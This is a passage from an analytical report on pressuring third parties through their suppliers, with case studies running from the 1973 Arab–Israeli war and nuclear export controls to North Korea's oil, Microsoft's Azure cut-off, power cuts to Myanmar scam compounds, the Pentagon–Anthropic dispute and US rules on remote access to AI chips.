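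On 24 October, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned President Nixon that he might act alone if the United States would not join him in enforcing the ceasefire. The United States put its forces on higher alert. The warning also led it to press Israel to let food and water through to the trapped army, and Israel did.

Arab states were also trying to influence Israel through Washington that month, by cutting off their oil. Hufbauer and colleagues say they aimed to punish support for Israel and restore the 1967 borders. The 1990 edition of the collection counted the embargo as a success. Pape counts it as a failure, because the United States and the Netherlands refused to change their policies towards Israel and the Arab states gave up. The pressure failed to move Washington, so Israel did not have to decide how to respond.

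The two attempts are useful to compare because both put pressure on the same country through the same go-between, within weeks of each other. The Soviet Union threatened to send troops, which could have led to war between nuclear powers, whereas the 1990 edition estimates that the oil embargo cost its targets 0.4 percent of their national product. The Soviet Union also demanded much less, since sparing a surrounded army was a smaller sacrifice for Israel than giving up the land it had taken in 1967.

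The United States also had its own reason to save Egypt's Third Army. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wanted to negotiate with Egypt afterwards, and a humiliated Egypt would have been a poor partner. This makes it hard to say how much the Soviet threat achieved. It may have done little more than hurry the United States towards something it already partly wanted to do.

In Sobelman's remaining case, the coercion had a much uglier purpose. In September 1938, Hitler threatened war over the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Britain and France, desperate to avoid fighting, told the Czechoslovak government that it would face Germany without them if it didn't give up the territory. It gave way, but it had no means of holding Germany to its assurances, and Germany occupied Prague six months later. Both steps worked here too, which shows that indirect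 coercion can serve an aggressor as easily as someone trying to stop a harm.

### A supplier that dropped its customer

In 1973 and 1938, the go-betweens were patrons that could withdraw protection as well as goods. China's dispute with France in the early 1990s was closer to pressure on an ordinary supplier. France had agreed to sell Taiwan frigates and 60 Mirage fighter jets. China froze imports from France, according to Hufbauer and colleagues, and shut French companies out of Chinese contracts. In January 1994, France promised to authorise no more arms sales to Taiwan.

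Under the supplier's condition, the profit France would forgo (R) had become smaller than what it stood to lose in the Chinese market (p × T). But the promise covered only new contracts, and Taiwan still received its Mirages. Taiwan had also ordered 150 fighters in 1992 from the United States, which China could not deter in the same way. China got France to stop signing new contracts with Taiwan, but this hardly limited what Taiwan could buy.

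### The French reprocessing plants

The closest precedents for using a supplier to curb a dangerous activity come from the nuclear trade. A reprocessing plant chemically separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or in bombs. In the mid-1970s, France agreed to sell such plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and the United States tried to stop both sales.

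South Korea had begun secret work on nuclear weapons, partly because President Park Chung-hee doubted that American troops would stay. The United States and Canada put pressure on South Korea directly, and Hufbauer and colleagues list it as the target. Indirect coercion would most obviously have meant threatening France, which was supplying the reprocessing plant. American officials asked Seoul to cancel the plant, and when it refused they warned that the whole relationship was at risk, including the security guarantee. They also held up financing for an American power reactor. Canada, which was also selling South Korea a reactor, made its cooperation depend on Seoul giving up reprocessing.

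South Korea cancelled the deal in January 1976, and France let it withdraw. Hufbauer and colleagues put the economic cost to South Korea at zero, because the threats were enough. Pape also counts this as one of his five successes, though he calls its causes "quite unclear" and says he credited sanctions because he had no firm evidence for another cause.

Supplier leverage succeeded with South Korea, but the supplier that mattered was the United States, not France. South Korea could have replaced a French plant more easily than it could have replaced the American army. The United States controlled that army itself, so it could put pressure on Seoul directly. Seoul could also be fairly sure that the Americans would not abandon it after it complied, because they wanted to keep the alliance and would lose by ending it.

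The United States had less to withdraw from Pakistan, and Pakistan wanted a nuclear weapon more. India had defeated Pakistan in 1971 and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Canada acted first. Hufbauer and colleagues record that between 1974 and 1976 it pressed Pakistan to accept stricter safeguards and give up reprocessing. Pakistan refused, and Canada stopped supplying fuel and parts for the reactor it had built near Karachi.

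In August 1976, Kissinger offered Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, attack aircraft if he gave up the French reprocessing plant, and warned that Congress would otherwise cut off aid. Bhutto refused. France didn't welcome American pressure either, because it had signed a contract, had arranged for international inspection of the plant, and didn't like the United States telling it what to sell. In December, France announced that it would export no more reprocessing plants but that existing contracts would stand.

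France changed its mind slowly. It proposed redesigning the plant so that the plutonium would come out mixed with uranium, which would have made it much less useful for bombs. Pakistan insisted on the original design, and France stopped the project in 1978. By then, French engineers had handed over much of the design information.

So France did eventually act. Pakistan refused the altered plant, even though the change would have left it able to make reactor fuel. A customer that only wanted fuel would have lost little by accepting, so the French offer was a useful test of intentions as well as a possible compromise. The most attractive feature of conditional supply may be that a well-chosen condition burdens a harmful customer much more than an innocent one.

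But Pakistan already had another way to make a bomb. A uranium weapon needs a much higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Centrifuges can raise that share, a process called enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company. He returned home with centrifuge designs in 1975 and was soon running an enrichment programme at Kahuta. He bought parts from many European companies, and export rules often didn't cover them yet.

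The United States restored aid to Pakistan after the French cancellation, then cut it off again in 1979 over the enrichment programme. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance, so it soon set the sanctions aside and offered more than $3 billion in aid. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

The pressure therefore worked on France but not on Pakistan. Pakistan's gain from the weapon (B) was very large, and although losing the French plant delayed its plutonium route, it could enrich uranium instead. The coercer also had other interests, and once it needed Pakistan's help, its threats were no longer credible.

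Hufbauer and colleagues find the same division among nuclear cases generally. They think sanctions helped dissuade South Korea, Taiwan, Libya and Iraq from pursuing nuclear weapons, but not India, Pakistan, North Korea or Iran. They say that denying parts such as centrifuges and triggering mechanisms probably delayed the second group's programs by years, but that sanctions could no longer coerce leaders who had made the bomb an overriding goal. Pape would dispute that sanctions helped dissuade Taiwan, as the table above shows.

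Later sanctions against nuclear programmes did badly partly because the countries most likely to give in had already done so. Countries that depended on the United States, as South Korea did, tended to give up their programmes early or never start one. After the late 1970s, the governments that went ahead were mostly isolated, so Washington had little left to take away from them.

### Safeguards as a condition of supply

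India's 1974 nuclear test relied on Canadian supplies meant for peaceful use, and Canada responded by changing its terms for all its customers. According to Pape, it suspended uranium shipments to Japan and the European Community on 1 January 1977 until they accepted new safeguards. Both signed agreements in January 1978, promising not to use Canadian uranium for weapons or pass it on to third countries, but France refused the terms.

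This is a nearly pure case of conditional supply. Hufbauer and colleagues score it 9 for both Japan and the Community, the lowest score that counts as a success. Pape leaves it unsettled because there is no evidence that either had ever done what it promised not to do.

His objection is fair if the aim was to change conduct. Japan had little to gain from misusing Canadian uranium, so its B was close to zero and almost any threat would have been enough. But a condition may be useful even if most customers would meet it anyway, because it gives the supplier a promise it can enforce later and shows which customers will sign.

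India was harder to pressure through its suppliers. Pape notes that it got its uranium from the United States and Canada before 1974 and from France afterwards. When one supplier sets a condition, the customer can switch to another, so the suppliers had to agree on common terms.

Seven nuclear supplier states, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting secretly in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, listed nuclear materials and equipment that members would export only if the buyer accepted safeguards on them. Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses accounts, seals, cameras and inspections to check that nuclear material has not gone missing. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling reprocessing and enrichment plants, even under safeguards, because a buyer could later expel the inspectors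 and keep the plant.

Under the early rules, a country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and still build a bomb with material from a plant they didn't inspect. In 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden, the group closed most of this gap by requiring "full-scope" safeguards. A new customer had to accept inspection of all its nuclear material, not just what it imported. Members also agreed to control equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, including many of the kinds of parts Khan had bought.

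Nuclear supply conditions avoid several of the problems described in earlier sections. The rule applies before delivery, so the supplier doesn't have to cut off a customer that has come to rely on it. The inspectors work for an agency separate from the coercer, so an honest customer can more easily believe that its compliance will be recognised. Since all the main suppliers follow the same rule, a firm that turns down a sale has less reason to fear that a rival will take it. Some proposals for controlling AI chips borrow from this model.

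Still, the rule depends on members valuing it more than a particular sale. China joined the group in 2004 but kept building reactors for Pakistan, which didn't accept full-scope safeguards, arguing that it had agreed to build them before joining. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, then a promising strategic partner. India, whose conduct had prompted the group's creation, gained access to the market after three decades of restrictions. It accepted inspection of its civilian reactors but kept its weapons.

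### China's oil and North Korea's weapons

By the summer of 2017, sanctions on North Korea already had a poor record. *Sanctions Reconsidered* (Weissmann and Hagström, 2017) lists five nuclear tests between 2006 and 2016 and notes that people had been predicting the regime's collapse since at least the early 1990s. Kimberly Ann Elliott had argued in 1993 that no economic threat or reward would be enough if North Korea's leader saw the weapons as essential to survival, and that otherwise success would depend on commercial partners such as China.

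The American pressure on China described in the opening section produced limits on North Korea's oil imports. After North Korea's sixth nuclear test, in September 2017, the United Nations Security Council froze crude oil deliveries at their existing level and capped refined products, such as petrol and diesel, at 2 million barrels a year. In December, after another intercontinental missile test, it lowered the refined cap to 500,000 barrels, which American officials said was about a ninth of what North Korea had been importing. China voted for both resolutions.

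The limit on crude oil was much looser. The Council set it at 4 million barrels, or 525,000 tons, a year. That was slightly more than 38 North's estimate of China's usual deliveries, so China could comply without cutting them.

China did more on other goods. The Council had also banned North Korea's exports of coal, textiles and seafood, and Chinese customs figures showed imports from North Korea falling by almost 90% in 2018. This reduced the money North Korea could earn, though official figures don't include smuggling.

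North Korea soon got around the limits on refined fuel. Tankers transferred fuel to North Korean ships at sea, sometimes with their tracking signals off or under false names. In 2019, the UN panel of experts monitoring the sanctions reported a massive increase in such transfers and said they were making the oil caps ineffective. The United States asked for a halt to further deliveries because North Korea had already passed its yearly limit. China and Russia, two of the governments that had to judge the evidence, had reasons not to find it convincing. They wanted more evidence, and no halt followed.

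North Korea did change its behaviour for a while. It stopped testing nuclear devices and long-range missiles after November 2017, and in April 2018 its leader, Kim Jong Un, announced a formal halt. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to close the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the United States lifted most of the sanctions that followed the 2016 and 2017 tests. President Trump wanted more than Yongbyon, and the talks collapsed.

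The offer is the best evidence that the pressure hurt, because Kim was willing to give something up to end it. But it doesn't show that sanctions caused the pause in testing. He had declared his nuclear force complete after the November launch, and he may have stopped because he had learned what he needed. At Hanoi he offered to close one site, Yongbyon, but not to give up his weapons. American officials feared that lifting the main sanctions would leave them with nothing to trade for the rest of the nuclear program, while Kim had reason to fear that closing Yongbyon would bring further demands.

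In its December 2017 resolution, the Council threatened to restrict North Korea's oil further if it launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea resumed such launches in 2022, and that May the United States proposed lowering the crude cap to 3 million barrels and the refined cap to 375,000. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the proposal.

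After the veto, North Korea could reasonably put the chance of a cut-off (q) close to zero. China's relations with the United States had worsened greatly since 2017, and China had less to gain from helping. The written threat had not committed China to a cut-off, because carrying it out required a new vote.

North Korea then found a second supplier in Russia, which needed artillery shells for its war in Ukraine and later accepted North Korean troops as well. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, which ended its work the following month. Satellite images suggested that North Korean tankers collected more than a million barrels of refined oil from a Russian port between that March and November, over twice the limit for a full year. A customer with something valuable to sell can quickly find another supplier, even when its trade figures suggest that only one matters, as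 North Korea's once did with China.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that by 2025 North Korea had assembled around 50 nuclear warheads and had enough material for up to 40 more. In October that year, North Korea paraded a new intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-20. At the start of 2026, it had not conducted a nuclear test since September 2017, but it had kept producing weapons material throughout the pause.

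American pressure on China partly worked in 2017 but had largely stopped working by 2022. The pressure on North Korea may have led to a pause and an offer, but it never came close to achieving disarmament. Because China was reluctant, it is impossible to know whether a real oil cut-off would have achieved more. Elliott's argument suggests that it would not have if Kim believed the weapons kept him alive. Depriving the warhead programme of oil would probably not have stopped it either, since it needs little.

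## Pressing companies and utilities to cut off a user

A cloud company or electricity utility can cut off a customer with a few commands, and its contract usually allows this, whereas a government that agrees to cut off a customer still has to make its firms and border officials obey. Campaigners, the press and a company's own staff can also put pressure on the company, though they could never sway a government like China's.

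### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

The Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The newspaper had investigated jointly with the publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and added that its standard terms of service prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

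On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The cut covered specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services (Crouse, 2025, *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*). Microsoft's cybersecurity services to Israel continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

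No government is known to have threatened Microsoft. The pressure came from the reporting and from No Azure for Apartheid, a protest group of current and former employees that had staged a sit-in in Smith's office less than a month before. One of its organisers told The Verge, in a report that TechYes republished, that Microsoft had disabled only a small part of what it sold to the Israeli military. The forgone profit (R in the supplier's condition) was therefore small, which probably explains why the pressure worked so quickly. Bad publicity and staff unrest could outweigh that loss even though nobody could fine the company. EFF, an American digital-rights group, was raising similar concerns with Google and Amazon, and says neither gave a substantive reply.

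Microsoft had trouble detecting the harm on its own. In May 2025 it had said that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. Smith wrote that the later review did not examine the ministry's stored content, because Microsoft protects its customers' privacy. That review relied on the company's own business records, including records of how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account. Microsoft had them all along, but journalists with sources inside the unit knew what the storage was for.

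The surveillance may have continued elsewhere. The Guardian reported in a follow-up article, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon would comment, and nobody has publicly confirmed that Amazon took the data.

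If that report is right, the unit had moved its data about six weeks before Microsoft disabled the account. Microsoft could have prevented this by acting on the day the article was published, but it would have cut off a customer based only on a newspaper's claims. A supplier that investigates first makes fewer mistakes but gives a guilty customer time to leave.

The defence ministry still buys other services from Microsoft under terms that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft kept some leverage by cutting off so little, because the ministry could lose the remaining services if it broke the terms again.

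### Electricity for scam compounds

Across the river from the Thai town of Mae Sot, criminal groups in Myanmar run walled compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud strangers online. Until 2025 the compounds got much of their electricity, fuel and internet from Thailand.

China wanted the scam compounds in Myanmar closed, because Chinese gangs ran many of them and Chinese citizens were among the workers and the victims. In January 2025, traffickers lured a Chinese actor to the Thai-Myanmar border, and Chinese tourists began cancelling holidays in Thailand. Late that month, China's assistant minister of public security met Thai police and reportedly urged them to do more, saying that 36 Chinese gangs employed more than 100,000 people in the compounds (The Record's *Thailand cuts power supply to Myanmar scam hubs*).

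Thailand cut off electricity, internet and fuel to five areas on 5 February, hours before its prime minister began an official visit to China (Fortune, 2025). *Thailand pulls the plug on cross-border scams* (Armstrong, 2025) reports that Xi Jinping thanked her for the cutoff in Beijing the next day. China doesn't seem to have made an explicit threat, but Thailand wanted Chinese tourists back and earned little from selling power to the border towns.

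Thai officials gave different reasons for the cutoff. The interior minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said the compounds might find other sources, but that no one could now blame Thailand for supporting crime (The Nation's *Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet supply to parts of Myanmar* (2025)). A Thai security source said the aim was to force Myanmar to act against the gangs (The Nation's *Will Thailand successfully end call-centre gangs after utility cuts?* (2025)). Anutin's aim required only that Thailand stop selling, but forcing Myanmar to act depended on an authority there that was able and willing to close the compounds. The central government had little control over the area, and some of the local armed groups that did control it made money from the compounds.

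The lights were still on that evening in Shwe Kokko, one of the best-known scam towns, running off generators (Radio Free Asia (2025), in *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push*). Electricity use there fell by 40 percent, The Nation reported, and people in nearby Myawaddy began hoarding fuel. Thailand had already let a supply contract for Shwe Kokko expire in June 2023, at the request of Myanmar's military government, which was itself under Chinese pressure (Strangio (2023), in *Myanmar*). By 2025 the town had power again.

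Cutting fuel along with electricity was a sensible improvement, because generators need diesel. Locals told Frontier Myanmar that the fuel ban had the biggest impact of any measure. But the ban affected everyone in the area. The Nation's *Myawaddy in chaos after Thailand cuts power to Myanmar scam towns* (2025) describes the trouble it caused for households and hospitals. A furniture seller on the Thai side of the border estimated that her sales had fallen by a quarter.

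A compound can outbid its neighbours for whatever fuel is left. Suppose it earns 100 a month and spends 2 on electricity, while a shop earns 10 and also spends 2. If generators triple the cost of power, the shop's remaining income halves from 8 to 4, while the compound's falls only from 98 to 94. These figures are invented, but fraud on this scale must have very high margins.

In the weeks after the power cut, a militia that controls much of the area released about 7,000 people from the compounds. It's hard to attribute this to the cut, because China was pressing the militia and Myanmar's government directly at the same time. By October 2025, an AFP investigation had found new construction at the compounds and rows of Starlink dishes on their roofs. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had replaced the Thai connections.

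By then, a US congressional committee was looking into Starlink's role. On 22 October Lauren Dreyer, a SpaceX vice-president, announced that the company had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres. Myanmar's army had raided one of the largest compounds, KK Park, a few days earlier.

SpaceX had an easier job than Microsoft because it could tell roughly where a terminal was and didn't need to know what anyone was sending. But clinics, aid workers and ordinary residents near a compound may depend on the same service, and a rule based on location could cut them off too. The disabled terminals also show that the first cut-off had completely failed to keep the compounds offline, because the gangs could buy satellite dishes to replace the cables Thailand controlled.

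### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, each side said it was restraining the other. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, supplied the department on terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to negotiate the removal of those terms. When that failed, it told other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

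The fullest record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with lethal force.

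The department argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, and that a vendor should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits, which he saw as Anthropic claiming the right to approve military decisions.

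On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The government responded in four ways.

| Measure | What it demanded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post of 27 February | Every federal agency stops using Anthropic's technology | Blocked by the California court |
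| Hegseth's post of the same day | Every military contractor, supplier or partner ends all commercial activity with Anthropic | Blocked; the government conceded it had no basis in statute |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic is excluded from purchases for national security systems | Held unlawful on 27 August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Contractors keep Claude out of covered defence work | Upheld on 25 September and still in force |

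Like the Treasury's 2017 threat to foreign banks, Hegseth's post required companies to choose between doing business with the military and doing business with Anthropic. It also applied to work unrelated to defence. Contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it, concerned about the measures. One partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

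They did this even though Hegseth had no legal power to give the order. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that the department could enforce it by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it. Contractors could not be sure that a court would ever review those decisions.

### Whether the order threatened Anthropic's compute

Taken literally, Hegseth's post threatened Anthropic's supply of computing capacity. Anthropic rents that capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. A ban on "any commercial activity" would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The choice might not have been easy, because Anthropic is one of the world's largest buyers of computing capacity, and dropping it would have meant giving up a great deal of revenue.

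The formal designations were much narrower. Government lawyers said the § 3252 designation excluded Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems. That restricts what Anthropic can sell to the military, but not the chips it can rent. Judge Lin described the damage to Anthropic in terms of lost customers, lost revenue and a damaged reputation. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

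So compute was at risk mainly between 27 February and 26 March, when Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction. Even then the government did not withdraw the post. Its lawyer would not agree to an injunction against the ban on commercial activity and said the department would "take action as needed".

Once the measures were announced, Anthropic may have had little reason to comply. Hegseth called his decision final. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed, and Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company. If she read them correctly, the chance of keeping supply after complying (a) was low. But Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare the company if it agreed, and Michael was still negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei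 that the two sides were "very close".

Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and that it might well have made a quiet deal afterwards. If she is right, the pressure was aimed partly at other AI companies.

### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the company was not covered by § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. On the evidence before her, Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests every new version before using it. The government dropped its claim about shutdowns during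 operations and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future update.

The judge left the department free to choose another vendor. She found the government's behaviour least persuasive. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had considered treating it as essential to national security. Officials later discussed how to work with the company on Mythos, its newest model.

Anthropic had to challenge the § 4713 designation separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic's brief, 2026). In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed what it called a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a conflict (MeriTalk).

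On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in a news report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

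The rulings can both stand because the statutes differ. Section 4713 covers manipulation by any person, while § 3252 requires an adversary. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. The two courts seem to have viewed the technology differently, though. Judge Lin emphasised that the two limits on military use were contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Washington majority emphasised that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Both are true of Claude, and a military buyer could reasonably worry about the second. It's less clear why declining to buy Claude would not have solved the problem.

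Contractors still have to treat the § 4713 order as binding. They may have to certify that they comply, report their use of Anthropic's products, and remove those products from covered work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take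 the case because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The request was still pending on 20 November.

### When officials may lean on an intermediary

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government, but not private companies, from suppressing speech. Microsoft could therefore have dropped an American speaker under its own terms without raising a First Amendment question. The difficult cases are those where an official tries to silence a speaker by pressuring a company the speaker depends on.

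The Supreme Court ruled on this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers called to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the books and recalled unsold copies. The publishers sued, and the court held that the commission was running an informal system of censorship, even though the distributor had technically been free to ignore the notices.

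*Backpage v. Dart*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2015, concerned pressure on payment companies. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified advertising website. Having already lost a lawsuit against a similar site, Craigslist, he wrote to Visa and MasterCard on official letterhead, asking them to stop serving Backpage and hinting that they might be liable for money laundering. Both companies cut off Backpage within days. The court ordered Dart to stop, holding that he could criticise Backpage and urge others to shun it, but could not threaten legal action to shut down speech that no court had found illegal.

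Federal authorities seized Backpage in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to charges that included facilitating prostitution. The authorities acted through criminal charges and warrants, which gave a court the chance to examine the evidence.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it. She had good grounds to investigate, because some insurance sold with the NRA's endorsement broke New York law. But according to the complaint, she also told executives at Lloyd's, an insurance market, that she would go easier on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. An official with power over a company may enforce the law against it, but may not offer it leniency in exchange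 for help punishing someone else's views.

Courts consider the official's tone and authority, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences when deciding if the official coerced the company. No single factor is decisive.

The supplier's condition helps distinguish persuasion, lawful licensing conditions and unlawful threats. A senator who gives a speech urging cloud companies to drop a reckless AI developer is using *persuasion*. The senator threatens no penalty, so T is zero. A *lawful licensing condition* does carry a penalty. For example, Congress might require every cloud company to verify its large customers or lose its licence. That penalty has a basis in law, applies to everyone in the same position, and depends on customers' conduct rather than their speech. An *unlawful threat* uses a penalty from an unrelated matter. For example, a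 regulator might hint that a cloud company's merger will go more smoothly if it drops a developer whose chief executive keeps criticising the government.

The same official can move from one to another in a single meeting, and proving it may be hard. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, people whose posts social media companies had removed could not show that government pressure was the cause, because the companies had their own rules and reasons. A supplier that was already looking for an excuse to drop a customer is also a poor witness to whether pressure made it do so. Winning may not bring compensation either. After the NRA's case returned to the appeals court, the court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

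### What remains unsettled for AI developers

Judge Lin relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument that the dispute with Anthropic was only about business. She protected what Amodei said in public and what Anthropic told the department about its limits, while the Washington majority looked at how Anthropic builds Claude. Speech and design are hard to separate when a developer trains a model to refuse a task, because that design choice can also express the developer's view of what AI should be used for. If courts treat such training as conduct, officials will have much more freedom to penalise it.

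Much also depends on whether the government is acting as a buyer or a regulator. It may choose its own vendors, and courts give it some leeway even when a vendor's speech influences the choice. Judge Lin refused that leeway because Hegseth had interfered in dealings between private companies. The § 4713 order falls somewhere between buying and regulating, since it restricts what contractors may use in the government's own work.

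A threat meant to stop dangerous training, regardless of the developer's opinions, would probably have a better chance in court, but the official would still need a statute to authorize it. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity failed for lack of one, so there was no need to consider speech. Foreign developers have weaker protection, and export-control law gives the government wide authority over chips that leave the country.

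### Access, cost and conduct

| Cut-off | Access | Cost to the target | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, some Azure services | Ended for one unit | Moving its data | No public sign that the surveillance stopped |
| Thailand, power, fuel and internet | Reduced, then partly replaced | Generators, scarce fuel | Militia released about 7,000 people; fraud continued |
| SpaceX, 2,500 terminals | Ended for those terminals | New connections | Effect on fraud unclear |
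| Pentagon, Anthropic | Defence sales lost; compute kept | Revenue and reputation | Anthropic kept its two limits |

The suppliers in the first three rows gave up little by acting, which made them easy to persuade but also suggests they were easy to replace. Cloud storage, diesel and satellite dishes are all available from other suppliers, so a customer with money could usually pay more and carry on.

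The release of workers from the compounds is the clearest change in conduct, and it required an armed group on the spot. Thailand's power cut may have helped by making the compounds less comfortable to defend, but it could not have freed the workers by itself.

Anthropic is the odd case because it had the most to lose and still kept its limits. It refused to drop them in February, when Hegseth was offering to spare it if it agreed. Doubts about whether complying would help came later, so they can't explain that refusal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided the one resource Anthropic could not easily have replaced, computing capacity on their scale, but no one forced them to withdraw it.

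## American chip rules that depend on whom a data centre serves

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has restricted how much computing capacity foreign data centres may rent to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, issued the restriction in "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". This is an interim final rule, so it took effect while the public could still comment on it.

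The United States is the coercer here, a chip seller such as Nvidia is the supplier, and a data centre abroad is the customer. The data centre risks losing its supply of American chips if it rents too much capacity to Chinese companies, the fourth and last party in the chain. Lawyers call this an *end-use control*, an export rule that depends on what an item is for or whom it serves.

### Renting what China could not buy

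The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent time on them in another country. This seemed lawful because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

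In October 2023, BIS required a licence for chips going to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. A Chinese cloud company could therefore no longer freely import the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. But the rule didn't mention Malaysian companies that imported chips and rented them to Chinese ones.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports the estimate, citing Nikkei Asia. Rental contracts are mostly private, so any such figure is rough. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia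 from selling to China. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones at home.

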